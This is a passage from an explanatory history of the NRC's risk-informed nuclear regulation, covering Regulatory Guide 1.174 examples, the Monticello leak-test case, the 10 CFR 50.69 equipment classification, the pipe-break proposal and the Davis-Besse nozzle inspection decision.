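The guide divides an application into four elements: define the change, analyse it, plan the monitoring and submit the request. For example, the owner of the invented two-diesel plant wants to do more diesel maintenance while the reactor is running, but the plant's technical specifications, the part of the licence that sets operating limits, restrict how long a diesel may be out of service. The owner proposes longer outages, which would make each diesel unavailable for about 44 more hours a year and raise its failure probability from 0.05 to 0.055.

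To define the change, the owner identifies the equipment, procedures and parts of the licensing basis that the change affects, considers why the NRC imposed the outage limit, and gathers the relevant data and engineering studies. The NRC expects licensees to use this work to find requirements to tighten as well as ones to relax.

The analysis covers defense in depth, safety margins and risk. The probability that both diesels fail independently rises from 0.0025 to 0.055 × 0.055 = 0.003025. Adding the common-cause probability of 0.002 gives 0.005025, so the frequency of core damage from this sequence becomes 0.03 × 0.1 × 0.005025 = 1.51 × 10⁻⁵ per year. ΔCDF is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per year. The chance that core damage leads to a large early release is still one in ten, so ΔLERF is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per year.

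Both increases fall in the "small" range, so the owner has to show the plant's total CDF and LERF. The totals should cover fires, floods, earthquakes and other hazards, both at full power and during shutdown. If the PRA omits some of these, the owner has to show that the omissions would not change the conclusion. A plant near the median of 5 × 10⁻⁵ that Siu and colleagues found is well below the guideline, provided that its figure includes all of these contributions.

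The owner could avoid most of this work by requesting 28 extra hours per diesel instead of 44, which would keep ΔCDF just under 10⁻⁶ and ΔLERF just under 10⁻⁷.

These figures are yearly averages, so they do not show short periods of higher risk. While one diesel is out for maintenance, the plant depends on the other, and blackouts would damage the core at a rate of 0.03 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per year, about 11 times the usual rate. For this reason, longer outage limits come with a programme that requires the licensee to check the state of the rest of the plant before voluntarily taking equipment out of service.

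Next, the owner plans how to monitor the change. Hours out of service are easy to count, but the failure probabilities in the model are harder to confirm. If the owner tests each diesel once a month, a 5 percent failure rate means an average of 1.2 failures a year, so a moderate change could take years to notice. The common-cause probability is effectively impossible to check at one plant, because at 0.002 the owner would expect one joint failure in 500 attempts to start both diesels, or about 40 years of monthly attempts. Yet this term now accounts for 40 percent of the calculated frequency. As a partial remedy, the NRC has licensees investigate the cause of important failures. When one diesel fails, the owner has to find out whether the same cause could disable the other.

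The NRC's main concern at this stage is a change that affects a whole class of equipment, such as less frequent testing of valves throughout a plant, because many components could then deteriorate together in a way the model did not include. If the analysis is uncertain, the agency expects the licensee to phase in such a change.

Finally, the owner submits the request, usually as an application to amend its licence. The request describes the PRA's key assumptions, the event trees and fault trees the owner altered, the effect on every important accident sequence and the results under other plausible assumptions. The owner must justify its methods and data. It may decline to provide risk information, in which case the staff judge the request by traditional engineering analysis. But if new information points to an unforeseen hazard, the staff will ask for a risk analysis, and they will not approve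 the change until they have reasonable assurance of adequate protection.

### Adding a portable generator

Suppose the owner also buys a portable generator and expects it to fail 30 percent of the time. A blackout now damages the core only if the generator fails too, so the frequency drops to 1.51 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.3 = 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year. Even with the longer outages, the plant's calculated risk is about 9 × 10⁻⁶ per year lower than the original 1.35 × 10⁻⁵.

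The portable generator would cancel the increase from the longer outages even if it failed 89 percent of the time, as long as its failures were independent of everything else in the sequence. That independence therefore deserves more scrutiny than the 30 percent. The model already includes a probability of 0.1 that the operators fail to restore power from any source. If the analyst counted the generator as one of those sources, the owner is crediting it twice. The generator may also be more likely to fail in the blackouts that matter, because a storm that destroys power lines can also block the crew's route for moving it.

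The result also depends on when the owner acquired the generator. The NRC wants the base PRA to describe the plant as the licensee runs it, including voluntary measures. If the generator was already on site and the PRA left it out, it belongs in both the before and after calculations. The frequency then rises from 4.05 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.52 × 10⁻⁶, an increase of 4.7 × 10⁻⁷. The NRC could still approve the change because the increase is very small, but the plant would become slightly less safe, whereas the first calculation made it look much safer.

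The NRC calls a bundle of changes like this a combined change request. It accepts such requests even if one part increases risk, but the licensee has to calculate the effect of each part as well as the net effect. The parts should normally be related, as the outages and the generator are, because both affect the same accident sequence. The package should not increase the risk from accident sequences that are already significant, turn minor sequences into significant ones or create significant new ones. The licensee also cannot offset an increase in more likely accidents, such as those that start with a ruptured steam generator tube, by improving protection against unlikely events such as earthquakes. Such a trade would often balance an increase that analysts can estimate fairly well against a reduction estimated from much weaker data.

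The generator is also a compensatory measure, which makes up for reduced capability elsewhere in the plant. The NRC gives temporary power supplies mounted on skids as an example. It prefers permanent engineered systems because compensatory measures often depend on staff programmes. Someone has to test the generator, keep it fuelled and practise connecting it. Licensees may rely on such programmes, but not excessively. Reliance may be excessive if a programme replaces an engineered system or if a lapse in the programme could stop such a system from working. The owner of the two-diesel plant has a reasonable case because it is keeping both diesels and using the generator as backup during their maintenance. Its case would be weaker if it wanted to remove a diesel permanently and rely on the crew to connect the generator in every blackout.

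### Standards and peer review

In 1998 there was no agreed standard for the quality of a PRA. The NRC's draft guide had cited a set of draft standards, but commenters found them unnecessarily demanding for many applications, and the agency removed the reference. Until a better standard was available, NRC staff assessed the PRA behind each application themselves. They could use peer reviews that the industry had begun to organize, but according to the Federal Register notice, these would not entirely replace the staff's own review.

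A companion document, Regulatory Guide 1.200, now describes how a licensee can show that its PRA is acceptable. In it, the NRC endorses a standard published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS). The 2009 version covers CDF and LERF for internal and external hazards while the reactor is at power. It grades its technical requirements in three capability categories, each requiring more detail, realism and plant-specific information than the last. Category II represents current good practice, and the NRC considers it sufficient for most applications.

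How good the PRA has to be depends on how much the decision relies on it. The NRC accepts a less rigorous PRA if the change reduces risk or can be supported largely by engineering arguments, but expects a more rigorous one if the calculated result is close to a limit. Since 2004, Commission policy has restricted qualitative arguments. If a hazard such as fire could affect the decision, and the NRC has endorsed a PRA standard for that hazard, the licensee should assess it with a PRA that meets the standard.

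In a peer review, independent analysts compare the PRA with the standard and record its shortcomings. The licensee corrects each shortcoming or explains why it does not matter for the application, and tells the NRC about any that remain open. Peer review can catch departures from accepted methods, but it cannot supply what those methods leave out. The NRC acknowledges, for example, that analysts have no explicit way to calculate how the quality of a plant's organization affects its risk.

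### Longer intervals between leak tests at Monticello

Plant owners commonly use the guide to justify testing the containment less often. In an integrated leak rate test, workers raise the air pressure in the containment to about the peak expected in an accident, then measure how much air escapes. Plants originally had to do this three times in 10 years. The NRC later allowed plants with good results to wait 10 years between tests and, from 2008, up to 15 if they met certain conditions. The owner of Monticello, a boiling water reactor in Minnesota, applied in February 2016 to move permanently from 10 years to 15. The NRC sent the owner its approval and the staff's evaluation in *Monticello Nuclear Generating Plant* (Kuntz, 2017).

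Monticello had passed all four of its containment leak tests since 1980, with leakage between 0.62 and 0.82 percent of the containment's air per day against a limit of 1.2 percent. A longer interval between tests makes it more likely that an undetected leak will be present when an accident happens. At most plants, this would affect only the large early release frequency (LERF). At Monticello it also affects the core damage frequency (CDF), because some emergency pumps draw hot water from a pool inside the containment and may need the pressure there to keep working. A leak could reduce that pressure.

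The licensee and the NRC staff both compared one test in 15 years with the original three in 10, so their figures include the effect of the earlier relaxation:

| Per reactor-year | Licensee | NRC staff | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΔCDF | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ | At most 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ for a very small increase |
| ΔLERF | 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.29 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ for a small increase |
| Total LERF | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.05 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |

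The two sets of figures differ mainly because the staff removed two credits the licensee had taken. The licensee had assumed that cooling the containment would keep the pumps working after a large pipe broke, and that water sprays would remove enough radioactive material from the air to turn some large releases into small ones. The staff found that the licensee had not adequately justified either credit.

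Without them, ΔLERF was 29 percent over the limit and total LERF was 5 percent over. On a strict reading, the NRC would not normally consider such a change. The staff approved it anyway because both results were close to the guidelines and they did not expect the true values to be significantly higher. They had reason to think their estimate was pessimistic, because it treated every core-damage accident caused by lost containment pressure as a large early release and gave no credit for portable pumps at the site that did not need water from the pool. But the estimate also assumed that earthquakes would not enlarge existing leaks. If an earthquake turned every small leak into a large one, ΔLERF would be about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. The staff regarded this as an extreme case.

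The licensee had also lowered its risk estimate during the review. In February 2017 it reported that lost containment pressure would add 2.47 × 10⁻⁶ to the CDF. By the end of March, after crediting additional operator actions and the containment cooling, it reported 4.5 × 10⁻⁷. The staff rejected the credit for cooling but left the other revisions in place. Removing pessimistic assumptions is legitimate, since the NRC wants realistic PRAs, but a licensee whose first result is too high has an incentive to look for pessimistic assumptions and not for optimistic ones.

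Fires accounted for 57 percent of the total LERF. Peer reviewers had examined Monticello's fire model in 2015, but Kuntz reports that the staff did not review its methods, because this type of application needs only an order-of-magnitude estimate of fire risk. A total that depends so heavily on a rough estimate cannot show whether the plant is 5 percent above the limit or somewhat below it. This supports the NRC's decision to blur the boundaries. In a close case like this one, the outcome therefore depends more on the staff's judgement than on the calculation.

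That judgement took account of more than the risk figures. The plant had a good test record, and the amendment did not change how often workers had to test individual valves and penetrations for leaks. The licensee must also inspect the accessible surfaces of the containment before each full test and during at least three other outages between tests. If the containment's performance deteriorates, the plant should stop using the 15-year interval.

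## From 2001: sorting plant equipment by its contribution to risk

Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, an owner usually asks for relief from one requirement at a time, as Monticello's owner did with its leak test. The owner of the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, wanted relief for a large share of its equipment at once. Much of that equipment required expensive special treatment because it was classified as safety-related, but it seemed to do little to prevent accidents.

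The NRC described this history in the notice that added the resulting rule to the Code of Federal Regulations. In March 1996 the owner asked to match its quality assurance to each component's importance, and the NRC agreed in November 1997. The savings were disappointing because the replacement for a worn-out, unimportant part needed less quality assurance but still had to satisfy separate rules on accident conditions, earthquakes and pressure equipment. In July 1999 the owner asked for an exemption from many of those rules.

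The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) granted the exemption on 3 August 2001. South Texas sorted its equipment into four groups (high, medium, low and no risk significance), and the exemption applied to safety-related equipment in the bottom two. The owner planned to do the sorting over the rest of the plant's licensed life, so the NRC approved the method and the main elements of the replacement treatment without checking the final result for each component. In *STP Nuclear Operating Company, et al., South Texas Project* (2001), the NRC argued that the exemption served the public interest because it let the plant and its regulator concentrate on the equipment that mattered most. The NRC refused some related requests, including an exemption from the general design criteria, which it considered unnecessary because the owner wanted to change how it bought and tested equipment, not what the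 equipment had to do.

At a briefing two weeks before the approval, a speaker urged the NRC commissioners to move quickly to publish a proposed rule that would make the exemption general. The speaker said South Texas had proved the concept, but wanted the rule to be less prescriptive about low-significance equipment than the South Texas approach. These slides were filed with those from the plant's own talk, Sheppard's *South Texas Project Presentation to the NRC Commissioners* (2001).

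### Four classes of equipment

The general rule, 10 CFR 50.69, took effect in December 2004. It is voluntary and applies only to light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant (developers of advanced reactors have a separate classification scheme). The rule keeps the old division between safety-related and other equipment and adds a second one, between equipment that is significant for safety and equipment that is not. Together they make four risk-informed safety classes, or RISCs:

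| | Safety-related | Not safety-related |
|---|---|---|
| Safety significant | RISC-1 | RISC-2 |
| Low safety significance | RISC-3 | RISC-4 |

A component is safety significant if losing its function could seriously harm defense in depth, safety margin or risk. RISC-1 equipment keeps all its special treatment and RISC-4 equipment had little to begin with, so most of the relief goes to RISC-3 equipment. The NRC expected this category to include a large percentage of the safety-related equipment at a typical plant.

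For RISC-2 equipment, the owner must now have a technical basis for any performance the PRA credits, monitor the equipment, and report any event that would have stopped it from performing a safety-significant function. The NRC imposed these duties because one component's low significance often depends on having another as backup. If the backup deteriorates, the first component may no longer belong in RISC-3. For the same reason, the owner must also have a technical basis for the performance of RISC-1 equipment when the PRA relies on it in conditions beyond its design, such as when a relief valve designed for steam has to pass water.

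### What RISC-3 equipment loses and keeps

RISC-3 equipment is exempt from requirements for quality assurance, code testing, qualification and event reporting, and from most of the NRC's maintenance rule, under which owners set performance goals and track whether equipment meets them. Owners still have to assess the risk before they take equipment out of service for maintenance. Suppliers no longer have a legal duty to report defects in RISC-3 parts.

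Some containment valves and penetrations, including those an inch or less across, also no longer need individual leak tests. The NRC argued that leakage would typically have to reach about 100 times the permitted rate before it significantly increased the risk to the public, because in the worst accidents the containment has failed or been bypassed altogether. The test of the whole containment, the one at issue at Monticello, is still required.

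RISC-3 equipment must still do its job in the prescribed accidents, including earthquakes, throughout its service life. An electrical part that might be exposed to hot steam must be designed to survive it, but the owner no longer has to prove this with a qualification test. The NRC also kept the requirement that metal parts resist fracture, because an earthquake could crack many brittle components at once. Pressure equipment in the highest code class, which forms part of the main barriers against a release, remains subject to the same repair and replacement rules whatever its risk class. The owner cannot use 50.69 to remove equipment or change its function.

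In place of the old treatment, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the owner to ensure "with reasonable confidence" that RISC-3 equipment can still do its job. The owner must inspect and test the equipment periodically and promptly correct any condition that would stop it from working. If a problem is significant, the owner must also find the cause and prevent a recurrence. The NRC never put a number on reasonable confidence, describing it only as less than the confidence that full special treatment provides and in keeping with each component's low significance.

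Some industry commenters thought it would be enough to run a pump briefly or to open and close a valve. The NRC replied that this does not detect ageing that could stop the component from working under accident conditions. It also said that if records from past earthquakes are the only evidence that a part would survive one, they must cover shaking as severe as the plant's design assumes. A part that worked after an earthquake may still have failed during the shaking.

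Yet the final rule dropped the draft's detailed instructions on treatment. The NRC also decided not to review each owner's treatment plans in advance, although states and public interest groups had asked for such reviews. It does review the sorting method in advance, and an owner needs a licence amendment to use it. Preventing excessive relief therefore depends mainly on the owner sorting its equipment correctly.

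### Two measures of importance

Most owners follow NEI 00-04, a Nuclear Energy Institute guideline that the NRC endorses with conditions in Regulatory Guide 1.201. For equipment in the PRA, the sorting starts with two importance measures, numbers that show how much one component affects the calculated risk.

Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the CDF that comes from sequences in which the component fails. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the CDF would rise if the component were certain to fail. A component is provisionally of low significance if its Fussell-Vesely importance is below 0.005 and its risk achievement worth is below 2, for both CDF and LERF.

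In its original state, the two-diesel plant has a blackout sequence frequency of 1.35 × 10⁻⁵ per year. One diesel's independent failure appears only in the branch where both diesels fail separately, which contributes 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year. If the plant's other sequences bring the total CDF to 3 × 10⁻⁵ per year, the Fussell-Vesely importance of that failure is 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 3 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.25.

The risk achievement worth calculation sets that diesel's failure probability to 1. The chance of having no diesel power rises from 0.0045 to 0.05 + 0.002 = 0.052, and the frequency of the blackout sequence rises to 0.03 × 0.1 × 0.052 = 1.56 × 10⁻⁴. Adding the 1.65 × 10⁻⁵ from the other sequences gives about 1.73 × 10⁻⁴, or 5.8 times the original CDF. The diesel fails both tests, so it stays in RISC-1.

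Now add two invented valves, each involved in sequences that total 3 × 10⁻⁹ per year:

| Component | Failure probability | Fussell-Vesely | Risk achievement worth | Provisional result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diesel | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5.8 | Significant |
| Minor valve | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 1.1 | Low |
| Very reliable valve | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 11 | Significant |

The two valves make the same small contribution to risk, the minor one because the plant can cope without it and the other because it almost never fails. Special treatment may be part of the reason for that reliability. If Fussell-Vesely importance were the only measure, the owner would be free to relax the treatment of both.

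The guideline also counts common-cause failures, which raises the diesel's Fussell-Vesely importance to 0.45. The common-cause failure itself has a risk achievement worth of about 100, above the threshold of 20 for such events.

The portable generator from the earlier example shows how equipment enters RISC-2. If it fails 30 percent of the time, it lowers the plant's CDF from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to about 2.06 × 10⁻⁵. Sequences in which it fails make up about 20 percent of the new total, so it is safety significant even though it is not classified as safety-related. The owner must then be able to support the 30 percent figure.

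### How the measures can mislead

An optimistic assumption in one part of the model can make equipment elsewhere look unimportant. In the two-diesel plant, operators fail to restore power in time with probability 0.1. If the analyst had assumed 0.0001, the blackout sequence would add almost nothing to the total. A diesel's Fussell-Vesely importance would be about 0.0005 and its risk achievement worth 1.01, and even the shared cause would fall below its threshold. The diesels would qualify for relief because of an assumption about the operators. The NRC therefore wants owners to check how the sorting changes if they remove such recovery actions from the model. Under the guideline, owners also raise and lower the probabilities of human error.

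A pessimistic estimate can have the same effect. Suppose a valve accounts for 0.8 percent of a CDF of 3 × 10⁻⁵ from internal events, which makes it significant. The owner then adds a deliberately pessimistic fire model with a CDF of 6 × 10⁻⁵, in which the valve plays no part. The valve's share of the combined total drops to 0.27 percent, below the threshold, although the valve matters as much as before. The pessimistic estimate can thus make relief easier to get, whereas in most PRA applications it would make relief harder to get. Owners therefore have to calculate importance separately for each type of hazard as well as for the total.

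A third problem is that the measures are calculated for one component at a time. If 100 valves each account for 0.4 percent of the CDF through different sequences, each passes the Fussell-Vesely test, but together they account for 40 percent. The rule requires owners to sort whole systems, not selected components. Under the approach the NRC describes, the owner first assesses the importance of each system function, then provisionally gives each component the class of the most important function it supports.

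### Hazards without a PRA, and the expert panel

When the NRC issued the rule, few plants had PRAs that covered every hazard and operating state. The rule requires at least a peer-reviewed PRA of internal events at full power. Owners may use simpler methods for other hazards, but these tend to keep more equipment in the significant classes. For example, an earthquake study may identify one set of equipment that could shut the plant down safely, without calculating how often an earthquake would damage the core. The guideline then treats everything in that set as significant. An owner with a full earthquake PRA can seek relief for more of that equipment, which gives owners a reason to build one.

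The next check is on defense in depth. The more likely an initiating event is, the more independent ways of dealing with it must remain if the component fails. The containment is checked separately because a PRA that measures only core damage and early releases may give little weight to equipment that prevents a late release. When four plants (Wolf Creek, Surry, Quad Cities and Palo Verde) tried the method on sample systems, NRC observers saw that the panels needed to consider equipment that removes heat from the containment over the long term.

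The plant's own expert panel makes the final decision. Between them, its members must know PRA, safety analysis, plant operation, design engineering and system engineering. In the notice, the NRC says at least three should have five years' experience at the plant and at least one should have worked on its PRA for three years. The panel also judges the many components that are not in the PRA. If its members cannot agree on a component, the component stays significant. All of them work for, or on behalf of, an owner that would benefit from a longer RISC-3 list, so the NRC requires the panel to document its reasons, which inspectors can examine.

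### Multiplying the failure rates

Finally, the owner has to estimate how much risk would rise if the downgraded equipment became less reliable. It raises the failure rates of all RISC-3 equipment in the PRA together and compares the increase in CDF and LERF with the limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174. The limits apply to the total increase from all the equipment the owner sorts under the rule, even if the sorting takes many years.

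Suppose RISC-3 failures appear in sequences that total 6 × 10⁻⁷ per year, and the owner multiplies the failure rates by five. If each sequence includes one RISC-3 failure, the total rises to 3 × 10⁻⁶, and the increase of 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ counts as small. If each sequence requires two separate RISC-3 failures, the total rises 25-fold to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, and the increase of 1.44 × 10⁻⁵ is over the limit. The owner therefore has to raise all the rates at once rather than test the components one by one.

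The choice of multiplier has little data behind it. In a 2004 meeting, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recalled that it had found a draft guideline's justification for a factor of five weak and had asked for a better one. The committee had raised the underlying problem earlier, in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, noting that owners decide on treatment after ranking the equipment, without quantifying the treatment's effect on CDF or LERF. The NRC accepted that it is hard to predict how much a particular change in treatment will affect reliability. Some commenters on the rule cited a study that found similar failure rates in commercial and safety-related equipment, but the NRC had not reviewed it and declined to draw broad conclusions from it.

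### Failures that cross systems

The most serious objection to the rule concerns common-cause failure. PRAs usually model shared causes within one system, such as a fault common to two diesels, and industry commenters themselves said that PRAs rarely model causes that cross systems. But an owner that relaxes treatment may apply the same cheaper purchasing, lubrication or testing to pumps and valves throughout the plant.

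Raising the failure rates does not solve this problem. For example, suppose two pumps in different systems each fail once in 100 demands. The PRA treats them as independent, so it puts the chance of losing both at 0.0001. Multiplying each rate by five raises this to 0.0025. But if a bad batch of lubricant has a 0.01 probability of disabling both pumps, the true chance of losing both is at least four times the owner's estimate, even with the raised rates.

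The NRC agreed that reduced treatment could weaken defenses against common-cause failures. It told owners they could not simply assume that a higher failure rate for every RISC-3 component would cover the possible increase in risk. When owners choose the new treatment, they have to consider common causes of failure and known forms of degradation, and keep the parts of the old treatment that prevent them. For instance, a motor-operated valve in a hot steam tunnel may need more frequent maintenance than an identical valve elsewhere because its grease breaks down faster.

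The rest of the NRC's reply depends on detecting problems early. Owners must collect test data on RISC-3 equipment, compare the failure rates with those they assumed, and review the results at least once every two refuelling outages. If reliability has fallen too far, they must improve the treatment or move the equipment back into a higher class. Under the NRC's inspection procedure, inspectors select three to five systems and check how the plant applied the rule to them.

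This reply is convincing for faults that show up in ordinary tests. If a plant has 500 similar valves, tests each four times a year and expects one failure per 1,000 tests, it should see about two failures a year. A fivefold deterioration would produce about ten, which the owner would probably notice within a year or two. The reply is weaker for faults that appear only in an accident. A batch of electrical parts that fails in steam, or a bracket that breaks in an earthquake, could pass every routine test. RISC-3 equipment no longer has to undergo the qualification testing that addressed such faults. Its suppliers also no longer have to report defects, which removes one way for a plant to learn that its parts share a flaw. The NRC thought such reports would be of limited use once plants treated their RISC-3 equipment in different ways.

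Pipes and other passive components raise a related concern. In a more recent audit of proposed sorting criteria, NRC staff found components that contributed less than 10⁻⁶ per year to the CDF but whose failure would lead to core damage with a probability above 10⁻⁴. In some flooding analyses, the probability was above 10⁻³ for areas that the criteria would have put in the low class. These components contribute little mainly because they seldom break. The staff warned that once they are in RISC-3, an owner could repair them with materials of "unknown failure probabilities", and the low estimate might no longer apply.

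### Slow adoption

Owners were slow to use the rule. They had to pay for the PRA review, the panel and the licence amendment before they saved anything, and the savings would come gradually, as parts needed testing or replacement. One commenter had warned that requiring an amendment would discourage applicants. The NRC kept the requirement because judging a PRA and its sensitivity studies takes discretion, and there was no objective checklist for owners to satisfy.

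In 2004 the industry expected the first full applications to come from Wolf Creek and Surry. The Vogtle plant in Georgia became the pilot instead, and its two operating reactors received the first approval in December 2014, ten years after the rule took effect. Dozens of other reactors have followed, most since 2018.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has continued to adjust the rule. Its *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposed letting owners use risk-informed alternatives to the quality and qualification clauses in the latest standard for electrical safety systems. In July 2026 the rule still listed only the older standards.

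### The pipe-break proposal

The NRC had less success using risk estimates to change which accidents a plant must withstand. In December 1998 its staff had separated two kinds of reform. One would change which equipment needed special treatment, and it led to 50.69. The other would change the technical requirements themselves, including the design basis accidents.

The second reform mainly targeted the rule on loss-of-coolant accidents. The rule requires a plant's emergency cooling to cope with a sudden, complete break of the largest pipe in the reactor's cooling circuit, even if offsite power is lost and another component fails. Such a break is very unlikely, but the requirement affects how large pumps must be, how fast diesel generators must start and how much power the reactor may produce.

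In 2005 the NRC proposed an alternative rule, 50.46a, that would have divided pipe breaks by size. Smaller, more likely breaks would have stayed under the existing requirements. Plants would still have had to cope with larger ones, but their analysts could have assumed that offsite power was available and that no additional component failed. Owners could then have used the extra margin to raise reactor power or relax other limits.

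This proposal depended on much weaker evidence than the sorting of valves and pumps. No commercial plant had had a complete break in a main coolant pipe, so the NRC had to rely largely on expert judgement to decide which break sizes were rare enough for less strict rules. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards objected in 2006 that the draft did not preserve enough defense in depth against the larger breaks. The NRC published a revised proposal in 2009, and a draft final rule reached the commissioners in December 2010.

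The Fukushima accident happened three months later. The staff withdrew the draft in 2012 to reconsider it in light of the accident, and the NRC dropped it in 2016 while cutting back lower-priority work. In the July 2026 regulations, section 50.46a was still an unrelated rule on reactor vents.

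## 2000–2016: accidents, near misses and what the models left out

By 2000 the NRC was granting relief based on PRAs, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, wanted it to stop until the PRAs improved. In *Failing the Grade* (2000), David Lochbaum, the group's nuclear safety engineer, complained that owners calculated the CDF of an ideal plant that obeyed every rule, had no design errors, did not age, had a reactor vessel that could not break and employed people who seldom made serious mistakes. He said they also ignored radioactive material outside the core, such as used fuel in storage pools. Each of these omissions would make the calculated risk too low.

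The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards answered that autumn in *Union of Concerned Scientists Report*, a letter to the NRC's chairman. The committee denied that the agency's use of PRA was endangering the public, and thought Lochbaum had exaggerated the gaps.

### The completeness dispute

Lochbaum's best-documented complaint was that PRAs left out design errors. Plants reported 3,540 of these errors between 1985 and 1994, almost one a day. At a 1999 briefing, the NRC's research director, Ashok Thadani, agreed that PRAs did not deal with design failures and called this "a recognized weakness". He explained that a plant either has a design error or does not, so the error is not a random event. That makes failure statistics hard to apply, but an analyst could still estimate the probability that a plant has an error nobody has noticed.

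The committee replied that most such errors are trivial. In one NRC study, about 8 percent of the design problems from 1990, and only about 1 percent of those from 1998, could have changed the CDF by as much as a few accidents per million reactor-years. A bare count of errors therefore exaggerates the danger, but analysts can judge the severity only of errors that someone has found.

The committee said that PRAs left out reactor vessel failure because analysts put its frequency below 5 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, even allowing for radiation making the steel brittle, and not because they assumed it was impossible. The committee also argued that inspection programmes kept failure rates close to those in the models as plants aged. Both arguments depend on inspectors finding the damage in time.

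The two sides also interpreted the evidence on human error differently. Lochbaum cited an Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory study of 20 recent events at nuclear plants. Human performance accounted for an average of more than 90 percent of those events' importance, compared with 5 to 8 percent of the risk in PRAs. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the PRA figure is a share of all calculated risk, while the study covered events in which something had already gone wrong. The committee said many experts thought PRAs gave operators too little credit, but it agreed that human error was one of the largest uncertainties.

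Lochbaum also compared one estimate with experience. Boiling water reactors have a backup system that injects a neutron-absorbing liquid if the control rods fail. One owner estimated that this system would fail once in 16,666 demands. Lochbaum calculated that if this rate were typical, tests at all 35 US boiling water reactors would turn up one failure every 40 to 119 years. A quick search of NRC files found that three plants had reported the system disabled between 1996 and 1998, and one had been without it for at least 13 years. Some equipment that plants declare inoperable might still have worked, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

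He also found large differences between similar plants. Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas share a standard design, yet their owners' results for a flood in the same electrical room differed tenfold. The committee pointed out that sister plants often differ in equipment and procedures, but conceded that the results also depend on who does the analysis. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, a later post on the Union of Concerned Scientists' blog, notes that industry analysts had earlier put the risk from the Browns Ferry fire at less than 1 percent of the NRC's figure, a gap it attributes to immature models and scarce data.

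The committee accepted that PRAs needed quality standards, that many treated fires and shutdown poorly, that analysts should study storage pools, and that the public should be able to see the PRAs behind regulatory decisions. (Lochbaum had worked from summaries that were years out of date.) The committee rejected a halt to the use of PRAs. It acknowledged that models might be missing accident sequences, but considered it "unlikely that any major contributors to risk have not been identified", because so many different people had used the method.

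### Davis-Besse and the inspection deadline

Within two years, events at Davis-Besse, a pressurized water reactor in Ohio, tested that confidence. The reactor's cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode ordinary steel. The control rod mechanisms pass through nozzles in the vessel head, a steel lid six inches thick. In 2001 another plant, Oconee in South Carolina, found cracks running around some of its nozzles. If such a crack grew far enough, the pressure could eject the nozzle and leave a hole in the vessel.

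The NRC asked owners of vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December 2001 or explain why they could safely wait. According to CBS News, Davis-Besse was one of 14 plants due for inspection that autumn. Its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reconstructed what happened next in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

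The NRC had good reason to suspect that Davis-Besse had a leak, which its licence did not allow. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles, and three had the dangerous kind of crack. But officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown, and nobody could get it without shutting the plant down. So they drafted an order on the ground that the plant might be hazardous, and used Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC had written for licence changes, to judge whether it was. In mid-September, staff concluded that the plant satisfied only one of the guide's five principles, compliance with regulations, and they later doubted that it satisfied even that one.

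In late November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order was ready and asked whether the company could offer anything to avert it. FirstEnergy offered to run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler, assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed, and shut down by 16 February. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing". NRC staff valued the dedicated operator, but learned after the decision that this person would also have other duties.

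GAO's consultants, three professors of nuclear engineering, described the deciding meeting on 28 November. Brian Sheron, the manager in charge, asked whether the staff could accept the February date, and three people objected. He then asked whether anyone thought it was unsafe to operate the plant until that date. Nobody did, and the NRC dropped the order. The second question was less likely to draw objections because staff had to believe the plant was unsafe, whereas being unsure was enough to object to the February date.

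### The estimate behind the decision

The calculation had two factors: how often a nozzle would be ejected, and how likely the core was to be damaged if that happened.

| | FirstEnergy | NRC staff |
|---|---|---|
| Nozzle ejections per year | 2.58 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻² |
| Chance of core damage after an ejection | 2.7 × 10⁻³ | 2.7 × 10⁻³ |
| Increase in CDF per year | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Added chance of core damage in seven weeks | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

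FirstEnergy assumed that earlier inspections would have caught most cracks. It also left out four nozzles at the centre of the head, which its contractor thought could not develop the dangerous kind of crack. The NRC staff gave no credit for the inspections and estimated 3.4 × 10⁻² ejections per year, which one staff member then lowered to 2.0 × 10⁻². More than two years later, the NRC could explain this reduction only as a move towards a best estimate. The NRC also rounded the seven-week figure down to 5 × 10⁻⁶.

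Even so, the staff's estimated increase in CDF was more than five times the 10⁻⁵ that the guide normally allows, and roughly doubled the plant's calculated total. NRC officials argued that the guide's limit applies to a yearly average, and that seven weeks at the higher rate averaged out to an acceptable increase. The consultants called this reading unusual. A short exposure does add less risk than a long one, but the NRC's separate guidance for relaxing technical specifications suggested a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ on the added probability of core damage. The staff's figure for that probability was at least ten times the limit, and FirstEnergy's would have exceeded it too.

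### The cavity

Davis-Besse shut down on schedule in February 2002. In March, workers repairing a nozzle found a cavity the size of a pineapple next to it. Leaking boric acid had eaten through the full six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, about 0.2 inches thick at that point, had held in water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch, and it had bulged and begun to crack.

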